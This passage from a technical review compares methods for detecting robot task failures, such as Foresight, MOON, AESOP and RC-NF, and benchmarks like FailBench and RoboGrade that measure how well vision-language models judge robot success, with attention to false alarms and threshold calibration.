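The simulated tests covered ten tabletop tasks in LIBERO-Long, four longer ones in ManiSkill-Long, and four household tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K that also required the robot to move around. The team compared Foresight with four other methods. FAIL-Detect and RND look for signals inside the policy that differ from those in successful runs. SAFE trains a classifier on such signals, and Gauge uses a video world model trained on successful runs.

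The table gives balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would score 0.50 on either measure.

| | LIBERO-Long | ManiSkill-Long | BEHAVIOR-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps in a successful run | 253 | 1,484 | 8,557 |
| Balanced accuracy, Foresight | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
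| Balanced accuracy, best other method | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| ROC-AUC, Foresight | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| ROC-AUC, best other method | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Foresight leads most clearly in balanced accuracy on the longest tasks. The balanced accuracies are probably somewhat too high for every method, because the researchers tried 15 tolerances and reported the one that worked best across the three rounds of testing. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the choice of tolerance, and by that measure Foresight's lead is small or absent.

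Foresight may also be using the length of the run as a clue. The classifier receives the position of each step, and a run that continues after most successful ones have finished has probably gone wrong. When the team trained Foresight on one policy's LIBERO-Long runs and tested it on another's, ROC-AUC was only 0.64, but balanced accuracy was 0.90. With a fixed threshold on the peak score, a balanced accuracy of 0.90 would require a ROC-AUC of at least 0.80, so some of the accuracy must come from how the threshold changes over time. The researchers don't report results for a detector that only counts steps, which would have been a useful comparison.

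On real robots, Zhang and colleagues tested three policies on a small ReactorX arm and one on a larger Franka arm. Foresight had ROC-AUCs from 0.79 to 0.93 and was the best method in three of the four cases. The samples were small, with 120 runs for each ReactorX policy and 44 for the Franka policy.

A detector trained on one real-robot policy did not always work on another. ROC-AUC was 0.94 when the detector was trained on runs of π0.5 and tested on ACT, but 0.56, close to chance, when it was trained on ACT and tested on π0.5. The researchers suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes in ways that ACT doesn't. For example, it may miss the toy lion, pick up the banana and then return for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT could raise a false alarm during such a recovery.

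The team doesn't report detection delay, only whether the detector raised an alarm at any point in the run. The calculation takes about 0.18 seconds on an Nvidia H200, a data-center chip that few robots could carry. The team also doesn't report results on unseen tasks. They divided the runs at random, so the detector had trained on other runs of the tasks it was tested on.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) does report when the alarms came. Its detector scores both the current scene and the predicted one, and raises an alarm if either score is too high. The table shows results for two policies on the same ten LIBERO tasks. Alarm time is how far into a failed run the first alarm came, averaged over failed runs and given as a fraction of the run. A missed fault counts as 1.

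| Scene that the detector scores | OpenVLA: balanced accuracy | OpenVLA: alarm time | π0: balanced accuracy | π0: alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Predicted | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Either | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Scoring the predicted scene alone raised the alarm only slightly earlier. Using both scores helped more, partly because each run then had two ways to trigger an alarm. These alarm times don't measure detection delay, since nobody marked when each failure began.

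### Measuring the gap between prediction and reality

Foresight never checks whether its predictions come true. After the robot moves, a second design measures how far the real scene is from the predicted one. This is closer to the loop of predicting, acting and comparing, but it compares vectors instead of predicates.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, studied this gap in world action models, which predict future images as well as the robot's movements. They turn the predicted and real images into vectors and calculate a consistency score,

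c = exp(−0.1 × d),

where d is the average squared difference between the vectors. A perfect prediction scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the difference grows.

In one simulated example, the model predicts that a door is closed when it is open, so the robot chooses the wrong action and gets stuck. In others, the model predicts that a grasp will succeed when it fails, that the arm's path is clear when it is blocked, or that a stamp will land within the paper when it doesn't.

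The researchers averaged the score over each run and tested how well it separated successes from failures. ROC-AUC was 0.77 for a model doing kitchen tasks with one arm and 0.88 for another doing tasks with two arms. Both figures exclude tasks in which failed runs were at least as consistent as successful ones. The researchers also adjusted each score using the average for its task. A monitor on a new task would have neither advantage, and it would have to flag failures before the run ended.

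The tasks that Ruan and colleagues left out show how this design can miss faults. In some failed runs, such as attempts to turn on a tap, the robot stalls and the scene stops changing. The model then correctly predicts that nothing will move, so the consistency score is high. They call this background collapse. If our robot stops in front of the closed fridge, the predicted and real images will match, but a monitor that checks open(fridge) after the action will still find it false.

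The same problem can occur after the apple slips from the gripper, because the model makes each new prediction from the latest images. Once the apple is on the floor, the next prediction can show it there, so the discrepancy may last for only one short sequence of movements. In a predicate-based monitor, by contrast, holding(apple) remains in the expected state until the plan changes.

A large discrepancy can also be harmless, because predicted images contain visual errors unrelated to the task. In *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, Qin, Tan and Wang (2026) therefore train a network to identify which mismatches matter. Their system, FAVOR, compares each predicted frame with the real one and also takes into account the movements between them. In simulation, it separated failed from successful runs with a ROC-AUC of 0.992, but its alarms and recovery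 attempts raised success rates only slightly. On LIBERO, they added 0.25 percentage points to the policy's success rate of 97.85%. On a harder version, with far more failures to prevent, they added 0.38 points to a success rate of 72.60%.

### When the model imagines success

Most recordings used to train world models show robots succeeding, so a model can learn to predict success whatever the robot does. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this optimism bias. They altered successful movements in ways that should make them fail, such as weakening the grip or opening the gripper too soon, and used 12 versions of world models to predict the result. Nine showed success more than half the time, according to automated judges that agreed with people in over 85% of cases.

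Further training on successful runs made the bias worse. One model's completion rate for ordinary tasks rose from 14% to 92%, but the share of failures it correctly predicted fell from 49% to 23%.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, confirmed the problem on a real Franka arm, running the altered movements to make sure that they failed. After the model was trained on successes in that setting, its predictions were closer to the successful outcome than to the real one in 65 of 71 failures. This measure exaggerates the bias somewhat. In a separate set of 15 failures, it counted 13 predictions as successes, but human judges counted only 8.

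Optimism bias affects the two designs in opposite ways. Suppose the policy is about to lift an apple with too weak a grip, and the apple will fall:

| What the model predicts | Classify the prediction, before the lift | Compare with the real scene, after the lift |
|---|---|---|
| The apple stays in the gripper | Looks like a success, so no alarm | Large discrepancy, so an alarm |
| The apple falls | Looks like a failure, so an alarm | No discrepancy, so no alarm |

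If its model is too optimistic, a system like Foresight can miss a coming failure. The failure becomes obvious once it appears on camera, because the scene no longer matches the prediction, but this later alarm matters if the robot is lifting something fragile, such as an egg. A very accurate model can predict the failure in advance, but comparing the predicted and observed scenes then won't detect it because they match.

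It is unclear how much this bias affects Foresight. Its predictor was trained on failed runs as well as successful ones, which should reduce the bias. The classifier could also learn to recognize small differences in the predictions before a failure, even if the predictions mostly resemble successes. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how often the predictions are too optimistic.

Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by training the model on failures they caused deliberately. They altered successful movements by different amounts, ran them, and added both the failures and the movements that still succeeded to the training data. On the Franka arm, the resulting model made success-like predictions for 10 of 30 failures, compared with 27 of 30 for a model trained only on successes.

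The repair also increased false alarms in simulation. On one set of LIBERO tasks, the researchers raised an alarm whenever the model's own estimate of success was 0.5 or below. The repaired model missed 30% of failures, compared with 80% for a model with the same amount of ordinary training. False alarms rose from 31% to 38% of successful runs. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.45, which is below chance, to 0.66.

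### Wrong failures at the wrong time

World models predict some failures, but often not the ones that happen. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models by running a policy entirely inside each one. The policy chose its next movements from the model's predicted images instead of real ones. They compared these imagined runs with runs of the same policy in a simulator or on a real humanoid robot.

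In the main simulated test, with 20 two-armed tasks and five policies, they checked three things:

- Type of failure. The models' estimates of how often planning failures and execution failures occurred were wrong by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Two sets of runs in the simulator itself differed by only 6 points.
- Stage of failure. The models gave almost no information about which policies tended to fail at which stage. The correlation with the simulator was between −0.12 and 0.10, compared with 0.90 when the researchers repeated the simulator runs. In a task that involved sorting blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of runs and while placing a block in 16%. One world model put these figures at 6% and 46%.
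- Conditions for failure. The researchers found 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the models underestimated the change. For example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut one policy's success from 100% to zero. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

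WorldFailBench's results suggest that a world model's prediction of a failure is weak evidence about the cause, and that small changes in a scene can matter more than the model predicts. They don't give an error rate for Foresight, though. The benchmark doesn't include V-JEPA 2-AC, and it tests models as substitutes for a simulator, so an early mistake can affect every later image in the run. Foresight makes only short-range predictions, each starting from real camera frames.

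### Monitoring a policy and monitoring a plan

A robot with a language-model planner might use a policy to carry out each skill. Foresight could then watch the policy while another monitor checked the plan. They would detect different problems:

| What happens | Policy monitor | Plan monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The grip weakens while the robot lifts the apple | Can raise an alarm during the lift | May notice only after the apple has fallen |
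| The robot picks up a tomato because the planner named the wrong object | Sees a good grasp | Can notice if it compares the plan with the instruction and recognizes the tomato |
| The fridge door swings shut while the robot is at the table | Has no reason to treat the grasp as a failure | Can notice if the door is in view and a later step needs it open |
| The planner leaves out "close the fridge" | Sees every skill succeed | Can notice only by comparing the plan with the instruction |

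A policy monitor can react to problems that nobody has described as predicates, such as an unusual movement of the gripper. But it estimates only whether the policy is likely to complete its task, not whether that task belongs in the plan. A plan monitor takes into account what later steps require, but it can't detect a problem that its predicates don't cover.

The division is less strict when a policy carries out a long task by itself. In one BEHAVIOR-1K run, the robot had to cook two hot dogs but failed to grasp the first, and Foresight raised an alarm before the run ended. Foresight could learn what normal progress looked like because the team had collected 100 runs of that task. But a language-model planner can write a new sequence of skills for an instruction the robot has never received, and no runs of the whole sequence would exist to learn from.

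The two monitors also provide different information for replanning. Foresight outputs a score, which indicates that the run is likely to fail but not that the apple is on the floor. A predicate check can provide that detail. If an alarm from the policy monitor triggered this check immediately, the check could report the slip to the planner before the robot walked to the fridge with an empty gripper.

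## MOON: alarm thresholds in unfamiliar surroundings

*Foresight* tested its detector on tasks the detector had already trained on. When a robot moves to a new building, the guarantee on its false-alarm rate may not hold. *MOON* (2026) shows how much the rate can change. MOON is an agent that follows route instructions, such as "go past the sofa and stop at the second door", through simulated buildings. Its developers set the alarm threshold in the buildings where they had trained the system, then tested it in new ones.

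MOON adds a monitor and a recovery policy to a VLM trained as a policy. The VLM turns the instruction and the camera images directly into short movements (25 cm forward, a 15-degree turn, or a stop), so no language model writes a plan.

When the monitor raises an alarm, MOON deletes the policy's stored images of the trip so far. The developers chose this response after studying four similar policies. When these policies strayed from the route, their stored images tended to keep them going straight on. Deleting the images then raised success from 13.7% to 28.6%. Deleting them while the agent was still on the route, as a false alarm would, lowered success from 76.0% to 48.3%.

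### A score for being lost

At each decision, the monitor receives the instruction, up to nine images, the last twelve movements and the movements that the policy proposes next. It outputs a probability that the agent is lost and a probability that it is OK. The score is

m = ln(P(lost) / P(OK)),

averaged over the last three decisions. On R2R-CE, the first of two benchmarks, the threshold is 2.54, which corresponds to a steady 93% probability of being lost.

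Suppose the probabilities of being lost at three decisions in a row are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. Their log-odds are 1.39, 2.20 and 3.48, and the average, 2.35, is too low for an alarm. If the next probability is also 0.97, the average of the latest three rises to 3.05 and the alarm goes off, one decision later than it would have without averaging. MOON averages log-odds rather than adding them up as RoVLaP does, so a steady 70% stays at 70% in MOON.

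Like Foresight's classifier, MOON's monitor learned from labeled runs. The developers labeled a moment "lost" if the agent was more than 2 m from the correct route and mostly stayed that far away over the next 15 steps. The instruction describes what the agent should pass on the way, so the monitor can use it as a kind of expectation. But MOON never predicts what the camera should show, so it does not compare an expected state with an observed one.

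### A 10% threshold in new buildings

The developers set the threshold by conformal prediction, using the highest score from each of 635 successful runs on new routes through the training buildings. The table shows the results in new buildings. "Sound" runs are those that the policy completes when nothing interrupts it.

| | R2R-CE | RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen false-alarm rate | 10% | 7.5% |
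| False alarms among sound runs | 152 of 1,173 (13.0%) | 190 of 2,383 (8.0%) |
| Missed faults among failing runs | 291 of 666 (43.7%) | 697 of 1,286 (54.2%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Median detection delay | 13 steps | 21 steps |

The excess on RxR-CE is small enough to be due to chance. On R2R-CE it is about twice the typical chance variation for samples of this size, so the new buildings probably raised the rate. The change is still modest, perhaps because the new buildings shared a simulator, a camera and a style of instruction with the old ones.

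Missed faults were a bigger problem. This kind of monitor could not detect some of them, because in about 24% of the failing runs on R2R-CE, the agent never strayed more than 2 m from the route. It might, for example, have stopped too early. The alarms that did come were late, partly because of the averaging, since an agent walking straight covers more than 3 m in 13 steps.

The developers picked the tolerances that gave the highest success in the test buildings, so the reported success rates are slightly inflated. They also reused the R2R-CE threshold for a different task, finding a named type of object. Success on that task rose from 40.7% to 57.2%, but they don't report its false alarms, and they note that the guarantee no longer applies.

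### When an alarm ruins a good run

After deleting the images, MOON hands control to the recovery policy, which the developers trained on situations that had set off alarms. This sometimes rescues a failing run and sometimes ruins a sound one. Because the simulator can repeat a run exactly, the developers could count both:

| | R2R-CE | RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs rescued | 164 of 375 with an alarm | 317 of 589 with an alarm |
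| Sound runs ruined | 68 of 152 with an alarm | 97 of 190 with an alarm |
| Net gain | 96 runs | 220 runs |
| Success rate | 63.8% → 69.0% | 64.9% → 70.9% |

Whether responding pays depends on how many of the alarmed runs were sound. Let s be that share, r the chance that the response rescues a failing run, and b the chance that it ruins a sound one. Each alarm then adds, on average,

(1 − s)r − sb

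successful runs. This is positive as long as

s < r / (r + b).

On R2R-CE, r is 164/375 = 0.437 and b is 68/152 = 0.447, so the break-even share is 0.437/(0.437 + 0.447), or 49.4%. The actual share is 152 of 527, or 28.8%. On RxR-CE, the break-even share is 51.3% and the actual share is 24.4%.

The formula also fits an experiment in which the developers triggered the same number of alarms at random. About 63% of the alarmed runs were sound, which is above break-even. With the same r and b, the formula predicts that success will fall from 63.8% to 60.3%, and the actual success rate was 60.4%.

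A monitor that helps a weak policy can harm a strong one, because a strong policy has more successful runs that the monitor can ruin. The R2R-CE policy failed in 36% of runs. If a better policy failed in only 10%, and the monitor and the response worked as before, MOON would rescue about 25 of every 1,000 runs and ruin about 52. Rescued and ruined runs would be equal in number at a failure rate of about 19%.

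False alarms matter even more if the response is expensive. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated the break-even point for simulated robot arms that stop and start again after an alarm. They assumed that one reset costs as much as ten typical successful runs. If a share p of runs fails, the highest false-alarm rate worth accepting is

f* = p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failing run) / (cost of a false alarm).

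In one test, 13.7% of runs failed. The monitor caught 88% of these, but on average only 87 of the 220 allowed steps were left, so stopping early saved 0.079 resets per failing run. A false alarm added the equivalent of 1.24 resets, including the repeated attempt. With 0.159 failing runs for every successful one, the break-even false-alarm rate is 0.159 × 0.079/1.24, or about 1%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3%.

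These limits are so strict partly because a failure in the simulator only wastes time. Stopping a robot early is much more useful when it might break something. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened the policy so that it failed more often, alarms were sometimes worthwhile, as the calculation for MOON would suggest.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Many monitors measure how unusual a scene looks, on the assumption that robots fail in unusual scenes. That assumption can go wrong in both directions:

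| Case | Example | A monitor that detects only novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar and harmless | A drone flies over a keyboard, which it has never seen before | Raises a false alarm |
| Unfamiliar and dangerous | Another drone is sitting on the landing pad | Raises a correct alarm |
| Familiar but failing | A robot puts a book in a compartment it has often used, but not the one in the instruction | Misses the fault |

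Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, altered a simulated robot arm's camera images in two unfamiliar ways and found very different effects on the same policy. Covering part of each image with a black rectangle reduced the arm's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. When they changed the colors instead, the arm succeeded in all 100 runs. It is odd that the arm did better than with unaltered images, but nothing in this result suggests that the new colors did harm.

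A monitor can avoid false alarms from novelty by requiring a second sign of trouble, such as the scattered movements that Römer and colleagues measured. It can also have a language model judge whether the unfamiliar thing is dangerous.

### AESOP: a fast check, then a slow one

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach with a system named AESOP. The system works in two stages because a flying drone can't wait for a language model to reason about every decision.

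1. Check for novelty. An object detector lists what the camera shows, and a small embedding model turns the list into a vector. The system compares this vector with vectors stored from normal flights. It flags the scene if its novelty score is above the 95th percentile of the scores for normal scenes.
2. Judge the danger. A larger language model receives the description and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field. It chooses one of them or tells the drone to continue.

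While the language model runs, the flight controller keeps every fallback within reach, which usually slows the drone. The first stage took about 0.05 seconds on a computer small enough for a drone. The second stage took an average of 3 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 19 seconds with GPT-4, both running on remote servers.

The researchers tested the second stage on written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. In 500 simulated scenarios, a drone whose planner prepared fallbacks and allowed for the language model's delay always reached the fallback the model chose. The drone reached it in 23% of scenarios when the planner prepared fallbacks but ignored the delay, and in 15% when the planner looked for a fallback only after detecting danger.

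Sinha and colleagues also flew a physical drone in a few test scenes. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the first stage, and the language model correctly directed the drone to land as planned. When another drone occupied the landing pad, the model redirected the flight to a different pad. A conventional controller planned the flight path, so these scenes tested the language model's judgment of danger but did not test a plan written by the model.

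The second stage can cancel a false alarm, but its language model runs only when the first stage finds something unusual. AESOP therefore can't detect failures that look familiar.

### Failures that look familiar

The book in the table comes from an experiment in *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's monitor learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and objects normally move during each task. Its score rises as the current movement becomes less probable for that task. The researchers tested it on simulated faults: a gripper that stayed open, an object that slipped, and a book moving toward the wrong compartment.

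RC-NF had an average ROC-AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for GPT-5, the best of three VLMs. GPT-5 usually detected the gripper faults, but it scored 0.49 on the wrong-compartment fault, no better than guessing.

At first, the demonstrations showed the book going only into the back compartment, so any other destination was unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues then added demonstrations of the other compartments to the training data, which made the wrong movement look like something the robot often did. FAIL-Detect, which doesn't take the instruction into account, dropped to 0.5. RC-NF dropped to about 0.6 when the researchers removed its information about the task, but the full version hardly changed.

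A monitor can detect a familiar-looking failure by comparing the robot's movement with the instruction or by checking for progress. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a monitor that pairs a fast detector of erratic movements with a vision-language model, which checks for robots that move steadily but don't get closer to the goal.

### Three things a change can break

In new surroundings, the expected state, the grounding or the threshold can fail while the other two still work. Each needs a different repair.

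The expected state can be wrong because the new place works differently. Suppose our robot moves to a kitchen where the fridge door swings shut by itself. When the robot returns with the apple, the expected state includes open(fridge), but the camera correctly shows a closed door. A new threshold wouldn't correct the expected state, which will be wrong every time unless the planner accounts for how this door behaves.

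Grounding fails when the robot misreads a normal scene. In a driving simulator, AESOP's object detector sometimes described ordinary stop signs as "images of stop signs" because it had learned from real photographs. This error matters because a picture of a stop sign on a billboard is a real hazard for self-driving cars, and the tests included such hazards. For the main comparison, the researchers gave the text-based monitors the correct object labels. A robot in a real home would need better perception or a second look at the scene.

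A threshold can become outdated even if the score still ranks runs correctly, because successful runs in the new setting may all score higher. In an extreme case measured by Sinha and colleagues, a version of their fast check that compared images directly raised false alarms on 5% of normal scenes when the stored images included the test routes, and on 57% when they did not. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set another monitor's threshold for 5% false alarms and got 26.5% on new tasks. Changes can also come from the robot itself, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware and drifting sensors among the causes.

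MOON's increase from 10% to 13% is small by comparison. Its monitor learned to recognize when the robot is off its route, which can look similar in many buildings. A novelty score instead rises with anything new, including harmless differences between streets.

Thresholds can also cause frequent alarms in familiar surroundings if designers set them per moment instead of per run. Mahato and Ren trained a monitor on the internal signals of their policy. In runs with the black rectangle, it separated the moments just before a failure from earlier ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.97, although the training and test runs shared starting layouts. With shifted camera images, this fell to 0.69. They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from individual moments in runs with unaltered images, and the monitor averaged 3.3 warnings per run in those same runs. Some of these runs failed, so not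 every warning was false. MOON avoids this by calibrating on the highest score in each run.

### Can recalibration fix the threshold?

If designers can guess how the surroundings will change, they can include similar changes in the calibration data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this for low-level policies by adding runs with clutter, extra objects and reworded instructions to both the training and calibration data. They tested the result on a physical arm under harder conditions, including new objects and different lighting.

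The reported values are F1 scores averaged over nine alarm settings. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected.

| Monitor | F1 with the policy π0 | F1 with the policy π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on ordinary runs | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Trained and calibrated with altered runs | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always raises an alarm | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The altered runs improved the monitor for both policies, but with π0 it still had a lower F1 score than a monitor that always raises an alarm. Constant alarms score well on F1 when most runs fail, because F1 doesn't count successful runs that correctly trigger no alarm. Even so, the lower score shows that this monitor was far from reliable. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may not help with changes they didn't anticipate.

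No calibration method can guarantee a false-alarm rate for successful runs in arbitrary new conditions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that this would require either assumptions about those conditions or examples of failure. In practice, someone has to collect successful runs in the new surroundings and set the threshold again.

### Few tests on physical robots

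Almost all of these measurements come from simulators, and none test a monitor of language-model plans on a physical robot. The systems that monitor such plans have had little testing in unfamiliar places. DoReMi's tests with new foods and backgrounds were simulated, and VLM-DEWM's physical trials used only known parts. Neither team measured how the false-alarm rate changes when a physical robot moves somewhere new.

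Physical tests of other monitors are also small. RC-NF detected a drawer that closed during a task and a ball that someone had moved, each within 0.1 seconds, but the researchers present these as examples and don't count false alarms. In *RoboMonitor* (2026), the monitor for a robot that packed reels detected 15 of 18 failures in 40 trials and never triggered a recovery by mistake. With so few trials, the true rate of mistaken recoveries could still be as high as 7% per trial, and the trials weren't designed to test new surroundings.

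Tests of this size can detect a large increase in the false-alarm rate but not a moderate one. If moving to a new kitchen raised the rate from 5% to 57%, ten successful runs would usually be enough to notice. A laboratory would need more than 800 successful runs to detect an increase like MOON's, from 10% to 13%.

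## FailBench and HelpMeOut: missed faults and false alarms measured

Researchers can test a monitor on far more cases by using recordings that other laboratories have already labeled. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt succeeded. The best model was wrong about one time in four. A second benchmark, HelpMeOut, gives monitors an accurate list of a simulated person's actions instead of camera footage, and tests whether they can tell a mistake from an unusual but acceptable way of doing a household task.

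### One question, 13 models

Twelve of FailBench's sources show real robots and two show simulated ones. The set contains 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally while a policy or a person controlled the arm. In most of the others, someone staged the mistake or altered a recording afterwards. The team kept each source's labels and inspected about a quarter of the recordings by hand.

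Each model received the instruction along with a video, a series of still frames or, for two sources, pictures from before and after the attempt. The instruction serves as the expected state and the recording as the observed one. The models judged finished attempts, so FailBench doesn't measure detection delay. It also leaves out planning failures.

| Model | Kind | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
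| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | General | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | General | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | General | 0.65 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 |
| RoboReward | Failure detector | 0.62 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot tasks | 0.61 |
| ViFailback | Failure detector | 0.59 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot tasks | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | General | 0.53 |
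| RoboFAC | Failure detector | 0.51 |
| FailSense | Failure detector | 0.50 |

These averages weight each source equally. When the team pooled all the recordings instead, Gemma did slightly better than Gemini, so the order of the top two means little.

All five specialist failure detectors scored below every general model except the smallest. Each also scored below the general model it was built from. The drop was negligible for Guardian and FailSense, but 6 points for RoboReward and 9 for ViFailback, the small VLM that Zeng and colleagues trained to diagnose failures.

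### Guardian on its own tests and on others

Guardian's developers reported much better results. Across four test sets, three of them their own, Pacaud and colleagues found that Guardian correctly judged 91% of successful steps and 76% of failed ones, a balanced accuracy of about 0.84. FailBench includes recordings from two of the team's own sets, and Guardian did well on these too:

| Recordings | Guardian | The general model it started from |
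|---|---|---|
| BridgeDataV2-Fail (Guardian team) | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| UR5-Fail (Guardian team) | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Average of the 11 other sources | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The way the team made its training failures may explain part of the drop. They turned successful real recordings into failures by changing the instruction so that it no longer matched the recording, or by replacing the final picture with the first one to show no progress. Guardian detected 96% of the failures with an unchanged scene, but only 61% of those in which the robot moved the right object and left it in the wrong place or state. A robot that fails in practice has often moved something, so learning to spot an unchanged scene may not help much elsewhere.

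Some of the drop could also come from the change to video. The team's two sets are the only ones in FailBench made up of before-and-after pictures, the type of input Guardian trained on. FailBench's comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

RoboFAC's published accuracy of 80.6% is misleading because 960 of the 1,204 recordings in its test set showed failures, so a model that labeled every recording a failure would score 79.7%. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

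A more recent detector also improved mainly on a robot included in its training data. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a VLM on 52,598 recordings, including some of a low-cost arm called the SO-101. Training raised balanced accuracy from 0.88 to 0.95 on new recordings of that arm. On recordings from laboratories and robots left out of the training, balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.78. The model received the same pictures before and after training, so a change of format can't explain this result.

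### Do newer models do better?

*RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, tested newer general models than FailBench did, using 2,301 real recordings from 23 sources. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether the task was complete with a balanced accuracy of 0.90, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 0.87.

FailBench and RoboGrade aren't directly comparable. RoboGrade gave each model a checklist of milestones for the task. GPT-6.1 Sol drafted its reference labels, and people reviewed about half of them. But Gemma 4 31B scored about the same on both benchmarks, 0.75 on FailBench and 0.74 on RoboGrade. This suggests that the newer models' higher scores reflect real improvement, although a single model is weak evidence.

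The improvement doesn't extend to every source. Chen tested three of the newest models on recordings from two collections that FailBench also draws on, giving them four pictures from each attempt:

| Model | SO-101 arms (268 recordings) | Other laboratories and robots (459 recordings) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

Four pictures can miss the decisive moment, so these scores may understate what the models could do with video. But the same models got four pictures in both columns and did much worse in the second.

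Newer models are also less accurate at judging what happened during a task than at judging its outcome. In RoboGrade, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly classified only 34% of the recordings in which the robot caused severe harm, such as serious damage to an object. It located fewer than half of the harmful events and repeated attempts within the allowed margin, which was usually three seconds. These errors matter for a monitor that should stop a robot before it does more damage.

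Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans robot tasks and follows their progress on live video, has similar difficulty judging partial progress. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model put video frames into the correct one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time.

### Contact is hard to see

In FailBench, models did best when an object's movement made the outcome obvious. Gemma reached 0.95 on RoboFAC's recordings of everyday tabletop tasks. Gemini reached 0.89 on a set in which a robot moved items between bins and most failures were timeouts.

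The hardest source was REASSEMBLE, in which people operate a robot arm to put together and take apart small parts on a board. No model scored above 0.60 on it in the main test, and the average was 0.52, barely above chance. A peg that stops just short of the bottom of its hole looks almost the same as one that is fully in, and a closed gripper can look as if it is holding an object it never touched.

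Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the type of visual evidence matters more than the robot or the task. They based this on a review of some of the errors and did not label every recording by whether success depended on movement or contact. The assembly scores fit their explanation, but the parts were small and unfamiliar, which could also explain the scores.

One remedy is to crop out irrelevant parts of the picture. The team gave Gemini four frames and the instruction, and had it draw a box around the area that would show whether the attempt succeeded. Gemini then judged the attempt from the cropped video. Its mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong. Gains were largest where the camera showed a wide scene and the important object was small, but on the assembly recordings the score rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

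Combining models helped even less. A majority vote among the three strongest scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, and tripled the cost. On the assembly recordings the vote scored only 0.55.

Better models can't recover information that the camera never captured. A person labeled 200 videos from public robot datasets for Chen and found 65 too unclear to judge as a success or failure. Touch and force sensors could settle some of these cases. VLM-DEWM tries this by checking the gripper's force after a grasp. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, but the models received only pictures, so the benchmark doesn't show how much these sensors would help.

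### When unclear evidence counts as success

In one FailBench failure that closely resembles our running example, a robot picks up an apple to put it in a bowl but drops it on the way, leaving the bowl empty. Gemma answered "success", and its written reasoning included the claim that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl.

Navasardyan and colleagues found other cases in which Gemma's reasoning included the doubtful point but still ended in "success". When a toy was left at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning mentioned whether it was inside but never settled the matter. In another case, some grapes seemed to be in the gripper in one camera view, and Gemma's verdict relied on that view even though two others showed them on the table. The researchers describe this as a general bias towards success, but they examined only a small share of the errors, mostly from Gemma, and followed no fixed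 protocol.

In other tests, some models were also biased toward reporting success. Gemini detected only 12 of 30 staged household failures in FailBench's main test. In its developers' tests, Guardian was more accurate on successes than on failures. In RoboGrade, the three weakest models overrated attempts by more than one point on average on a five-point scale. But RoboFAC and ViFailback returned "failure" almost regardless of the recording, and EOCV's image checker wrongly flagged 35% of successful actions while missing 13% of failed ones.

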